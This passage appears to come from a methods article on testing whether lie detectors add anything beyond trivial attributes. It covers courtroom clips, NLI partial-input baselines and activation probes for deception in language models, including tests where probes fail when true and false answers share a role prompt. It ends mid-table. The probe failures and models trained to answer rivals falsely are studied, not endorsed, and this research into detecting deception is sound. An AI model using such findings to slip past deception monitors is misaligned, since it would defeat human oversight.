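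Ngô and colleagues' face-based system, tested on nearly the same clips, looks more like B than A. It classified 79 of 116 clips correctly, against 78 for the sex rule. On the approximate counts behind the published results, its Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic is 9.7, with a p-value of about 0.002. That calculation assumes the clips are independent, which they aren't, but the p-value would still be about 0.03 if they carried only as much information as half that many independent clips. The system therefore probably picked up something besides sex. The partial test is less clear. The system labeled 77% of women's lies as lies but only 50% of men's, and it mislabeled truthful women more often than truthful men. The p-value for that pattern is 0.054, so sex may have influenced its answers too.

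### Is the detector more accurate than the rule?

A detector can provide information that sex does not without being more accurate than the sex rule, and B is an example. Someone choosing between the detector and the rule for these clips would care about accuracy, so it is also useful to compare their accuracy directly.

McNemar's test provides one. Suppose another invented detector is right on 92 clips:

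| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 67 | 25 | 92 |
| Detector wrong | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| Total | 82 | 39 | 121 |

The 67 clips that both got right and the 14 that both got wrong don't show which is more accurate, so the test uses only the 40 on which they disagreed. The detector was right on 25 of these and the rule on 15. If the two were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be right on any disagreement, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15, in either direction, would be about 0.15. The detector's advantage of 10 clips, or 8.3 percentage points, is therefore not significant. For a significant advantage, it would need to be right on at least 27 of the 40.

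The same advantage can be much stronger evidence when the detector and the rule disagree on fewer clips. If the detector had been right on all 82 clips the rule got right and on 10 others, it would have won 10 to 0, with a p-value of 0.002. Total scores are not enough for this test, so researchers need to publish the detector's answer for each clip, or at least the number of disagreements.

Sometimes the totals alone put an upper limit on the p-value. Şen and colleagues' system was right on 49 of 59 speakers. Always answering "truth" would be right on 35, and no rule based on sex would do better, because most speakers of each sex were truthful. Since the system made 10 errors, there are at most 10 speakers on whom only the rule is right. In that worst case, only the system is right on 24 speakers, which gives a p-value of 0.024. But the team reported the best of 24 results, and correcting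 for that could easily make the difference non-significant.

McNemar's test and the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test can disagree, because the first compares the detector's accuracy with the sex rule's and the second measures whether the detector's verdicts are associated with the truth within each sex. Detector B and the sex rule disagree on 52 clips and are each right on 26 of them, so McNemar's test shows no difference in accuracy. The detector with 92 correct answers doesn't significantly outperform the rule either. But if it correctly identified 40 of the women's lies, 8 of the men's lies, 17 of the women's truths and 27 of the men's truths, its Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic would be about 24.5, which would be very strong evidence that it adds something to sex.

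A detector that is truly more accurate than the best rule based on sex alone must be using other information, but a detector may also use other information without being more accurate than that rule.

### Shuffling labels within each group

The tests so far use a finished detector's answers, but restricted permutation can also take the training into account. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure, which is the ordinary permutation test except that the labels are shuffled separately within each group, in both the training and the test data. For the courtroom clips, researchers would shuffle the labels among the women and, separately, among the men. As before, they retrain and rescore the classifier after every shuffle, and the p-value is the share of shuffled scores that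 equal or exceed the real one.

Women still have more "lie" labels than men after every shuffle, so a classifier that can recognise sex will learn the sex rule from the shuffled labels too, and score about as well with them as with the real ones. Only a classifier that has learned something else will do better with the real labels. Mambreyan and colleagues' comparison of lie-trained and sex-trained classifiers rests on a similar idea, and restricted permutation would give a p-value for the gap between them.

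Chaibub Neto's simulations show how misleading a score can be without this comparison. In one example, the attribute had a correlation of 0.6 with the label and the data contained no real signal, yet the classifier reached an AUC of about 0.75. The restricted shuffles gave similar AUCs, for a p-value of 0.59. In another example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a real signal, the shuffles centred near 0.9, and the classifier reached about 0.98, which none of 10,000 shuffles matched. An AUC of 0.9 would therefore have been unimpressive on that dataset, although it is excellent on most.

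When the detector is already trained, only the test labels need shuffling. In the ten-statement test from the first section, room B contains three lies and one truth, and room A contains one lie and five truths. Shuffling the labels within each room gives 4 × 6 = 24 possible arrangements. The invented detector was right on seven statements, and it is right on at least seven in all 24 arrangements, so its p-value is 1, compared with 0.26 in the ordinary permutation test.

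Detector A gets 82 of the 121 clips right after every restricted shuffle, so its p-value is also 1. Detector B averages 63.8 correct answers after restricted shuffles, and fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would give it 82. These results agree with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which is essentially a formula for the same comparison.

For its p-values to be exact, Chaibub Neto's test assumes only that every arrangement of the labels within each group is equally likely if the detector has learned nothing about the label. Repeated speakers violate this assumption because labels from the same speaker tend to match. The remedy is again to shuffle whole speakers, this time within each sex.

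### Objections to restricted permutation

Chaibub Neto and his colleagues also used the average score after restricted shuffles to measure how much the classifier had learned from the attribute, and tested whether that average was above chance. They used the same average to estimate what the classifier would score without using the attribute.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues' main example was a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease from smartphone recordings of people walking. The patients were mostly older than the healthy volunteers, and the proportions of men and women differed too. The classifier's AUC was above 0.81. When they shuffled the labels only within six groups defined by age and gender, the AUC averaged around 0.7. They subtracted this average from the real AUC, rescaled the difference, and got a corrected AUC of about 0.66.

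A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, proved that the average generally misstates the attribute's contribution. Their proof uses a simple linear model. In terms of lie detection, let *a* be the effect of sex on a measurement such as pitch, *b* the effect of lying on it, and *r* the correlation between sex and the label, all in standard units. The link between pitch and label that comes from sex is *ar*. But the average link that remains after restricted shuffles is

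*ar* + *br*².

The extra term *br*² is part of the real signal, which the shuffling was supposed to destroy. It is zero only if lying has no effect on pitch or if sex is unrelated to the label.

In the courtroom data, most women's clips are lies and most men's are truths, so a restricted shuffle often gives a clip its original label back. It leaves about 57% of the labels unchanged on average, compared with 50% for an ordinary shuffle. The correlation between sex and label is *r* = 0.37, so about 13% of a real signal survives the restricted shuffle (*r*² = 0.13).

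Detector B averages 63.8 correct answers after restricted shuffles, about three more than its average of 60.5 after ordinary ones. Almost all of that excess comes from B's real ability to tell lies from truths, because it catches lies and recognises truths at nearly the same rates for both sexes. Using the restricted average to measure what B had learned from sex would wrongly attribute the excess to sex. By the same reasoning, the corrected AUC of 0.66 for Parkinson's disease may be too low.

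Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu (2019), in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems*, reached the same conclusion by experiment. They simulated cases with two measurements, one of which depended on the label. The attribute affected the other measurement in the same way whatever value the attribute took, so a classifier could not use the attribute. The average score after restricted shuffles should have stayed at 0.5, but it rose steadily as they strengthened the link between attribute and label. When the link was strong enough, the test for learning from the attribute gave a false positive.

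Chaibub Neto himself points out another weakness of that test. An average becomes more precise as the number of shuffles grows, so a researcher could make almost any small deviation significant by running more shuffles. To prevent this, he limits the number of shuffles to the number of test cases. The limit is reasonable, but it doesn't address Ferrari and colleagues' objection that the average itself is at the wrong value.

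Neither objection undermines the original use of restricted permutation, which is to test whether a detector adds anything to the attribute. If the detector adds nothing, then *b* is zero, the extra term disappears, and the shuffled scores are a fair comparison. If it does, part of its signal may leak into the shuffled scores and make the test less sensitive, but that can't produce a false positive.

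Spisak claims that restricted permutation fails to control false positives. He cites research on balanced permutations, a different scheme that allows only shuffles that mix the original groups evenly. Restricted permutation allows every arrangement within a group, so the problem with balanced permutations doesn't seem to carry over. In Chaibub Neto's simulations without a real signal, the false-positive rate of his main test was also close to the intended level, whether or not an attribute was misleading the classifier. Spisak's claim is more convincing for the test of learning from the attribute, given what Ferrari and colleagues found. Spisak also objects on practical grounds that the method requires retraining the classifier for every shuffle, which can be slow, and dividing an attribute such as age into categories.

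Ferrari and colleagues propose an alternative measure, the Confounding Index. They train a classifier repeatedly while strengthening the link between attribute and label in the training data from none to complete. They test each version twice, on cases where the link has the same direction and on cases where it is reversed. If the classifier does not use the attribute, the two AUCs stay equal. The index is the average gap between them and ranges from 0 to 1. The method needs plenty of data for every combination of attribute and label. The courtroom dataset has only 12 clips of lying men, so a training set with equal numbers from all four combinations could contain at most 48 clips, and would then leave no lying men for testing.

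Chaibub Neto and colleagues instead recommend checking which of the three variables (prediction, label and attribute) are still related when one of the others is held fixed, which includes the partial confounder question. They used this approach to test a common adjustment for age on phone data from 3,944 people, 796 of them with Parkinson's disease. The adjustment fits a straight line through each measurement against age and keeps only the differences from the line. The classifier's AUC rose afterwards, but its predictions were still related to age among people with the same diagnosis. Some of the measurements took only two values, and subtracting a sloping line from a two-valued measurement leaves a number that changes with age, so the adjustment had made age easier for the classifier to learn.

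### Shuffling the attribute instead

Spisak's own tests need only the predictions, the labels and the attribute, so they don't require any retraining. They also work with attributes such as exact age. In the partial confounder test, his software shuffles the attribute among the statements while preserving its link to the label:

1. Estimate how the attribute depends on the label, for example how common women are among lies and among truths.
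2. Pair up the statements at random. For each pair, decide at random whether to exchange the two attribute values, with odds that depend on how plausible the values would be in their new places.
3. Repeat this for 50 rounds to produce one shuffled copy of the attribute, and make 1,000 such copies.
4. Measure how well the real attribute matches the detector's answers, and do the same for each copy. The p-value is the share of copies that match at least as well as the real attribute.

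Suppose the software considers exchanging the recorded sexes of a woman who lied and a man who told the truth. Women supply 49 of the 61 lies and 27 of the 60 truths, so the odds in favour of the exchange are

(12/61 × 27/60) / (49/61 × 33/60) ≈ 0.2.

That gives a probability of about one in six. The opposite exchange, between a man who lied and a woman who told the truth, has a probability of about five in six. Two clips with the same label exchange sexes half the time. After many rounds, women are still more common among the lies, but the shuffled sexes have no other connection to the detector's answers. The full confounder test shuffles the labels in the same way, preserving their link to the attribute.

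The software has to estimate that link, so the test's reliability depends on how good the estimate is. Spisak explains that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. He cites Shah and Peters's theorem that no test of Ŷ ⊥ Y | G or Ŷ ⊥ G | Y can keep false positives at the intended rate for every possible distribution of the data and still have a useful chance of detecting a real effect. The ordinary permutation test, by contrast, needs no assumptions about the shape of the data.

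The theorem matters most for attributes with many possible values. The courtroom clips include many men, so their lies and truths can be compared directly. But there may be only one speaker aged exactly 43, and comparing her with a speaker aged 44 assumes that one year makes little difference. If the link between age and lying could change arbitrarily from one year to the next, no finite dataset could separate its effects from those of a deception cue. Spisak's software assumes that the attribute varies smoothly with the label and that the remaining scatter follows a bell curve. In his simulations, the test gave the right rate of false positives unless the data were very far from a bell curve.

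In the simulations, the partial test needed more data to detect weaker influences. With 1,000 cases, it almost always detected an attribute that accounted for about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 100 cases, the attribute had to account for about 12% before the test detected it 75% to 98% of the time. A non-significant result on a dataset the size of Real-life Trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest influence of sex.

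Very large datasets have the opposite problem. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (Raimondo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 28,088 people to predict seven sleep traits, such as insomnia and snoring. In the full confounder test, all the best models added information beyond age and sex (p ≤ 0.001). In the partial test, age and sex also influenced all the models except those predicting whether someone was a morning or an evening person.

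But the models' balanced accuracy was only 50% to 59%. A model that used only age and sex did about as well for most traits, and better for daytime naps and ease of getting up. With so many people, very little added information is enough for a significant result. Raimondo and colleagues reasonably concluded that they had no strong evidence that brain scans predict sleep independently of age and sex. A lie detector's p-value in the full test should also come with a measure of how much the detector adds, such as its balanced accuracy within each group.

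### Few cases, coarse categories and missing attributes

The main difficulty with the courtroom clips is that few show men lying. Detector B caught 8 of the men's 12 lies, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 86%. The women contribute more clips and more lies, so they dominate the combined result. Suppose a detector gave B's answers for women but did no better than guessing on men, catching 4 of their 12 lies and wrongly flagging 11 of their 33 truths. Its Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic would still be 5.5, with a p-value of 0.02. A significant combined result therefore doesn't show that a detector works for both sexes, and 12 lies are too few to establish whether it works for men.

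A group that contains only one label can't contribute to the test. In von Klinski and colleagues' first dataset, all answers to the same kind of prompt had the same label. Shuffling labels within each kind of prompt therefore changes nothing, and even a perfect lie detector would have a p-value of 1. This dataset can't be used to test whether a detector adds anything to the prompt type, so that p-value wouldn't be evidence against the detector. Such a test would require collecting false answers to ordinary prompts or true answers to role-play prompts.

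Coarse categories create the opposite risk, that a useless detector will pass. If researchers shuffle labels within two broad age groups, a detector can still benefit from age differences inside each group, and that benefit will be mistaken for lie detection. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues divided their Parkinson's data into two age groups, split at 58, the restricted shuffles scored much lower than with four groups, which shows that two groups failed to account for much of what the classifier had learned from age. Going from four groups to five made no difference. They recommend trying several divisions, but more groups mean fewer cases in each. Dividing the courtroom clips by both sex and age group, for instance, would spread the 12 lying men over several groups.

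None of these tests can account for an attribute that nobody recorded. Detector B adds information beyond sex, but it might be distinguishing defendants from witnesses, one courtroom's camera from another's, or one frequent speaker from the rest. Researchers can combine several recorded attributes into one set of groups, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did with age and gender. For the courtroom clips, they would first have to note each speaker's role, the trial and the recording conditions from the videos.

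## Does a predictive attribute prove that the detector used it?

A predictive attribute does not prove that the detector used it. If a rule based only on the attribute scores well, a detector could pass the test without detecting lies, but this doesn't show how any particular detector passed. An attribute explains a detector's score only if it predicts the label, the detector's input reveals it, and the detector's answers depend on it. On the courtroom clips, the sex rule shows that sex predicts the label, and Mambreyan and colleagues' sex classifier shows that people's movements reveal their sex, but neither result shows that a detector trained to detect lies relied on sex. The invented detector B was right on exactly as many clips as the sex rule, yet it treated women and men almost alike.

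### The debate over partial inputs

Language-processing researchers have argued over the same inference. In a task called natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to answer. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model without the premises and tested it on ten datasets. It beat the majority baseline on six of them. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it scored 69.0% against a baseline of 34.3%.

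Crowdworkers wrote the SNLI hypotheses, and the words they chose helped predict the labels. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) recount in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that words such as "sleeping" and "cat" were common in contradictions.

A hypothesis-only model plays the same role here as the sex rule does on the courtroom clips. Its score describes only the dataset because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, it is a different model from the ordinary one, which sees both sentences and can also learn to compare them. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of the field, nevertheless draws a conclusion about ordinary models when it remarks that above-chance scores on partial inputs suggest that models learn to exploit the cues.

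Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether an ordinary model ignores the premise. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. One hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the edited premise puts her in the Sahara, which implies it. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and usually be wrong.

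Srikanth and Rudinger made 600 such edits, half of them to SNLI examples. The ordinary model was right on about 73% of the edited SNLI examples (averaged from their results for each pair of labels), so it must have used the premises. Its accuracy was higher on the unedited test set, at 91%, which may mean that the hypotheses still influenced it or that the edited examples were harder. It was right only 42% of the time when the edit changed the answer from "leaves it open" to "implies". They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning sign but doesn't prove that models ignore the rest of the input.

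Elazar and colleagues found that whether models rely on a predictive attribute depends on the dataset. They replaced each premise with a random one, which should nearly always leave the hypothesis neither supported nor contradicted, and counted how often a model changed its answer. Models trained on the MNLI dataset kept their old answer in 18% to 53% of cases, so they often relied on the hypothesis alone. Models trained on three reading-comprehension datasets changed their answer more than 95% of the time, even though partial inputs predicted the label better in those datasets than in MNLI. Models that saw only part of the input there beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points.

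Failing to find a predictive attribute doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can contain a trivial shortcut even when every partial-input baseline scores at chance. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that neither word alone predicts the label but the two together always do. A model given both sentences can then score 100% using only the code words.

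They found a milder version in the real SNLI data. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the accuracy of their hypothesis-only model from 70.1% to 74.6%. The noun "camera", for instance, helped it recognise that "The young boy is crying" was a contradiction, presumably because captions that mention a camera tend to describe people smiling at it. (One could reply that this is weak but real evidence about the boy, not a quirk of the dataset.)

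Lie-detection datasets could contain a hidden shortcut in the same way. Suppose all the lies in a dataset come from women filmed in room A and men filmed in room B, and all the truths come from men in room A and women in room B. If the four groups are equally large, a rule based on sex or room alone scores 50%, but a rule that uses both scores 100%. Checking attributes one at a time would miss this shortcut.

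### Fixing or reversing the attribute

Researchers can better test what a detector uses by changing the link between attribute and label, then scoring the same detector again. They can hold the attribute constant, so that lies and truths no longer differ in it, or reverse the link, so that the value that went with lies now goes with truths.

A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose a detector adds *b* to its score when a statement is a lie and *a* when the attribute has the value that originally went with lying. The rest of the score is random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the attribute originally predicts the label perfectly, the average scores of lies and truths differ by *a* + *b*. The difference becomes *b* when the attribute is constant and *b* − *a* when its link is reversed. The AUC is

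Φ(difference / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Three invented detectors with the same original score then behave very differently:

| Detector | *a* | *b* | AUC, original link | AUC, attribute constant | AUC, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the attribute | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Uses both equally | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
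| Uses only deception cues | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A detector that uses deception cues can still have an AUC of 0.50 after a reversal. In the second row, those cues and the attribute cancel each other out.

A recent experiment outside lie detection shows how much detectors can differ in their use of a predictive attribute. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied AI judges that read the log of a failed task and identify the step where it went wrong. In 311 logs from one system, the benchmark's makers had inserted an error at one step, and as a side effect the system's written reasoning almost always stopped there. Picking the last step with reasoning, without reading any of the text, was therefore right in 310 of the 311 logs.

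Three general-purpose models scored only 56% to 59% on these logs, so they can't have been relying much on a cue that would have given them 99.7%. Four models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% to 100%. The researchers then moved the cue by adding plausible reasoning after the error. They tested two of the general-purpose models this way, and these lost 4 and 9 points, while the trained models lost 31 to 99. Any confusion caused by the added text can't fully explain the larger losses, because a classifier that couldn't see where the reasoning stopped lost only 9 points.

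The trained judges chose the step the cue had moved to in at most 8.4% of the cases they had previously got right. Most of their other new errors fell on different steps near the end of the log. A test that counted only answers that moved with the cue would have missed how much the judges depended on it.

Xu and Gao also recommend a check that needs no new data, which they call residual accuracy. It is the detector's accuracy on the cases that the attribute-only rule gets wrong. On the courtroom clips, these are the truthful women and the lying men, for whom the usual link between sex and label is reversed. Using the approximate counts from Ngô and colleagues' face-based system:

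| | Clips the sex rule gets right | Clips the sex rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sex rule | 78 of 78 | 0 of 38 |
| Ngô and colleagues' system | 58 of 78 (74%) | 21 of 38 (55%) |

A system that had learned only the sex rule would have got almost none of the 38 clips right. The drop from 74% to 55%, like the partial confounder test, hints at some influence of sex, but with only 38 clips, the 95% interval for the 55% runs from about 40% to 70%. Detector B scores 68% and 67% on the corresponding groups.

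Like the tests in the previous section, residual accuracy requires cases that the attribute-only rule gets wrong. When there are none, researchers have to create them. They can't change a witness's sex while keeping her testimony the same, but with language models they can put any answer after any prompt, or compare honest and deceptive text from a single model. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues made the second comparison in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, and the share of deception that a text-based detector caught fell from 89% to 2%.

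### One prompt for true and false answers

Von Klinski and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of this kind on lie detectors. Their role-play dataset uses 15 system prompts, one for each role. Five roles are real, such as the flat-earther, five are fictional, such as a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Each prompt describes the role without telling the model how to answer.

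For each role, the researchers collected yes-or-no questions on which the role's beliefs are wrong, 1,486 in all. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) gave a true answer to each question as an ordinary assistant and a false one in the role, for 8,916 responses in total. The researchers kept only questions on which all three models did this, and one researcher checked every question by hand. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

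In this first version, the prompt alone predicts every label, so the researchers made a second version in which both answers follow the same role prompt. The model's activations now come from a conversation in which a supposed flat-earther gives either the true or the false answer.

They tested eight probes from earlier work, one of them also in a version that they adapted to chat. The table names each probe after its training data and gives its AUC on Llama, averaged over the 15 roles:

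| Probe | What separated the labels in training | Own prompts | Shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | True or false statements, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Facts in chat | The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Dishonest instruction | An instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Untruthful instruction | An instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 |
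| Role-play | Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Did-you-lie | Honest or deceptive system prompts, with "Did you lie?" after the answer | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat | True or false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Helpful-AI | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| Self-description | "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |

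With their own prompts, the dishonest-instruction, did-you-lie and DolusChat probes all scored between 0.86 and 0.91. With the shared prompt, the first two fell below 0.5, while the DolusChat probe's score barely changed. The original prompts had perfectly predicted the label for all three, so we can't use that fact to tell which probes would fail.

Their training data offer a partial explanation. The dishonest-instruction probe was trained only on true statements, so its two labels differed only in the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own data, because when only the system prompt differs, a probe can learn whatever style the prompt induces instead of deception. In the DolusChat data, true and false replies follow the same prompt, so the prompt couldn't predict the label in training. Similarly, *Telling FIBS* (2026) added text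 that the model hadn't generated to some of its training data, so that a probe couldn't use the text's origin as a shortcut.

But knowing the training data isn't enough to predict the result. The untruthful-instruction probe was trained on almost the same data as the dishonest-instruction probe, yet on Llama it fell only to 0.824. On Gemma 3 the untruthful-instruction probe fell further instead, from 0.982 to 0.201, while the dishonest-instruction probe fell from 0.947 to 0.613. The two probes differ in how researchers computed them from the activations and in which network layer they read. The facts-in-chat probe, which looked stable on Llama, scored 0.215 on Gemma 4 with the shared prompt. A probe that passes on one model may therefore fail on another, even when it is trained the same way.

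### Reversing likelihood, belief and compliance

The shared prompt changes more than one thing. A model in the role of a flat-earther would normally give the false answer, so the true answer is now less likely and also disobeys the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built three smaller tests, each meant to set truth against one other property:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which false answers earn points, and most of the earlier answers in the conversation are false. By the final question, it expects the false answer almost with certainty and gives the true one a probability of roughly 1%. The test has 200 examples.
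- **Persona belief.** The prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The false answer matches her belief. This test also has 200 examples.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a particular format, such as square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and a false answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. The test has 400 examples.

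A probe that responds only to truth would score near 1 on all three, and a probe that mistakes the other property for truth would score near 0. The results for Llama were:

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts in chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Dishonest instruction | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Untruthful instruction | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
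| Role-play | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-you-lie | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Helpful-AI | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Self-description | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and all but the self-description probe failed the compliance test. The self-description probe had scored only 0.196 on the original data. Most probes evidently responded more strongly to a broken formatting rule than to a wrong sum.

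The researchers suggest that likelihood and compliance help explain the failures with the shared prompt. But on Llama, the compliance test predicts those failures poorly. The DolusChat probe has the lowest compliance score, 0.032, yet it was the most stable of the earlier probes when the prompt was shared. The facts-in-chat probe combines 0.105 with 0.885. A model's activations may well differ between breaking a rule about brackets and breaking out of a role, so a probe can be sensitive to one and not the other.

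The new probe offers more direct evidence. The researchers started from the facts-in-chat training data and added questions whose prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, for example by telling it to always answer "No". They included both answers and labeled the correct, disobedient one honest. With these questions added for the same two topics, the compliance score rose from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-prompt score from 0.885 to 0.975. Nothing else in the recipe changed, so the added questions very probably caused the improvement.

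Its perfect scores on the three tests are less impressive than they look because the researchers, as they acknowledge, designed its training data to remove these confounders. The role-playing data are a fairer test, since the probe saw no such roles in training. The full version, which adds questions on a third topic, scored at least 0.900 on all three models, with or without a shared prompt, which no earlier probe did. However, the shared prompt resembles the probe's training questions, because in both cases the true answer goes against the prompt. On Gemma 3, the DolusChat probe did slightly better, with 0.934 against 0.900.

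An AUC near 0 also doesn't show that the model no longer represents the true value. In the game with allies and rivals, Jayabahu used rewards to train a model until it answered rivals falsely every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 on the rival conversations, but a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The second probe's training examples were both more numerous and more varied, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made it succeed, but it does show that a probe could still recover the true value.

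### Why did the shared prompt lower the scores?

One possible explanation is that the true answers in the shared-prompt version are out of place, since the model wouldn't have written them in that role. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by putting both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt instead, so that the false answers were the ones out of place. Two of the probes that had collapsed recovered:

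| Version | Answers that fit their prompt | Did-you-lie probe | Dishonest-instruction probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompts | True and false | 0.901 | 0.862 |
| Shared role prompt | False only | 0.328 | 0.438 |
| Shared assistant prompt | True only | 0.991 | 0.819 |

Out-of-place text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and neither can the prompt alone. A probe that used only the prompt would score 0.5 whenever true and false answers share a prompt, but the did-you-lie probe scored 0.328 with one shared prompt and 0.991 with the other. Its output seems to depend heavily on whether the answer fits the prompt. This is the kind of shortcut Feng and colleagues described, one that can't be detected from the prompt or the answer alone.

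The bell-curve model above gives a rough idea of how much each influence mattered. Let *t* be the effect of truth on the probe's score, *p* the effect of the difference between the two prompts, and *f* the effect of fitting the prompt. True and false answers then differ by *t* + *p* with their own prompts, by *t* − *f* with the shared role prompt, and by *t* + *f* with the shared assistant prompt. Solving for the three effects gives (calculated from the AUCs in the table):

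| Probe | Truth (*t*) | Prompt (*p*) | Fit (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-you-lie | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Dishonest instruction | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

These figures depend on the assumptions that the effects add up and that the noise is the same in every version, so only the broad pattern can be trusted. The prompt effect also includes anything else that differed between the original prompts, such as likelihood, since the true answer was the likelier of the two in 83% of the original pairs. Still, the estimates suggest that the two probes failed for different reasons. The difference between prompts may have contributed most to the dishonest-instruction probe's original score but little to the did-you-lie probe's.

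The three reversal tests don't cover every shortcut either. On Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' did-you-lie probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 on the role-playing data with their own prompts, but only 0.171 with the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounders remain to be found.

The probe reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", so it may also have picked up the standpoint of the role the model was playing. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is lying by the role's standards, even though the statement is true and matches what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This would give a low AUC under the researchers' definition of a lie. The perfect score on persona belief is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't decisive. The prompt in that test only mentions a character's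 private belief and leaves the model free to contradict it, whereas under "You are a staunch flat-earther" the model is supposed to speak as someone who holds the belief.

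## How much accuracy survives on balanced or new data?

Much of a detector's accuracy can disappear once a trivial attribute stops predicting the label. Researchers test for this by balancing the data, so that the attribute is equally common among lies and truths, or by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. In a controlled experiment on fake product reviews, accuracy fell from about 88% to between 60% and 70%. Video detectors trained on the courtroom clips averaged about 70% on those clips and little more than 50% on lies filmed for research.

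### Balancing the courtroom clips

The simplest way to balance a dataset is to discard part of it. The courtroom dataset has 49 lies and 27 truths from women, and 12 lies and 33 truths from men. Keeping 27 of each from the women and 12 of each from the men leaves 78 clips. The sex rule is right on 39 of them, or 50%, so a detector can't gain anything by recognising the speaker's sex. But the smaller test is less sensitive, because a detector needs 47 correct answers, or 60.3%, to pass the binomial test, compared with 58.7% on all 121 clips.

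Weighting avoids discarding clips. A researcher calculates balanced accuracy separately for women and men, then averages the two figures. The sex rule again gets 50%. Ngô and colleagues' face-based system gets about 64% (calculated from the approximate counts), compared with its overall accuracy of 68%. Even if the clips are independent, the 95% interval for the weighted figure is wide, from about 54% to 74%, mainly because the data include only 12 lies from men.

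The training data need balancing too. A detector trained on unbalanced clips may learn to rely on sex and then do worse on a balanced test than it would have with balanced training. Balancing only the training data isn't enough. Suppose a detector has learned that smiling goes with lying, and women in the test clips happen to smile more. It will label more women as liars. If women also lie in more of the test clips, this will raise its accuracy even though it never learned a link between sex and lying.

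Researchers can balance only the attributes they have recorded. Mambreyan and colleagues found that leading methods did no better than chance on a dataset without the sex imbalance. The courtroom clips would also need balancing by role, trial and recording conditions, but there are too few clips for that. Researchers can control such attributes more easily while collecting the data.

### Fake reviews from the same source

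Loconte and colleagues found that 74 of the 289 reports they reviewed used the same family of hotel-review datasets, in which the genuine reviews come from TripAdvisor and paid crowdworkers wrote the fake ones. A classifier can therefore score well by distinguishing TripAdvisor users from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers may also never have stayed at the hotels, so the classifier could be detecting a lack of experience instead of lying.

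In *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022) separated these effects using smartphone reviews. They recruited 1,169 people through the research-participant website Prolific. Some wrote about phones they had owned, either honestly or by giving the opposite of their real opinion. Others wrote fake reviews of phones from brands they had never owned. The researchers added Amazon reviews with similar ratings, mostly of the same phones or other models from the same brand. They assumed these reviews were genuine because Amazon had verified the purchases. The final dataset had 4,168 reviews.

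They then trained the same kind of classifier on different combinations, always with equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews. They scored it by cross-validation:

| Fake reviews by | Genuine reviews by | What differed besides lying | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
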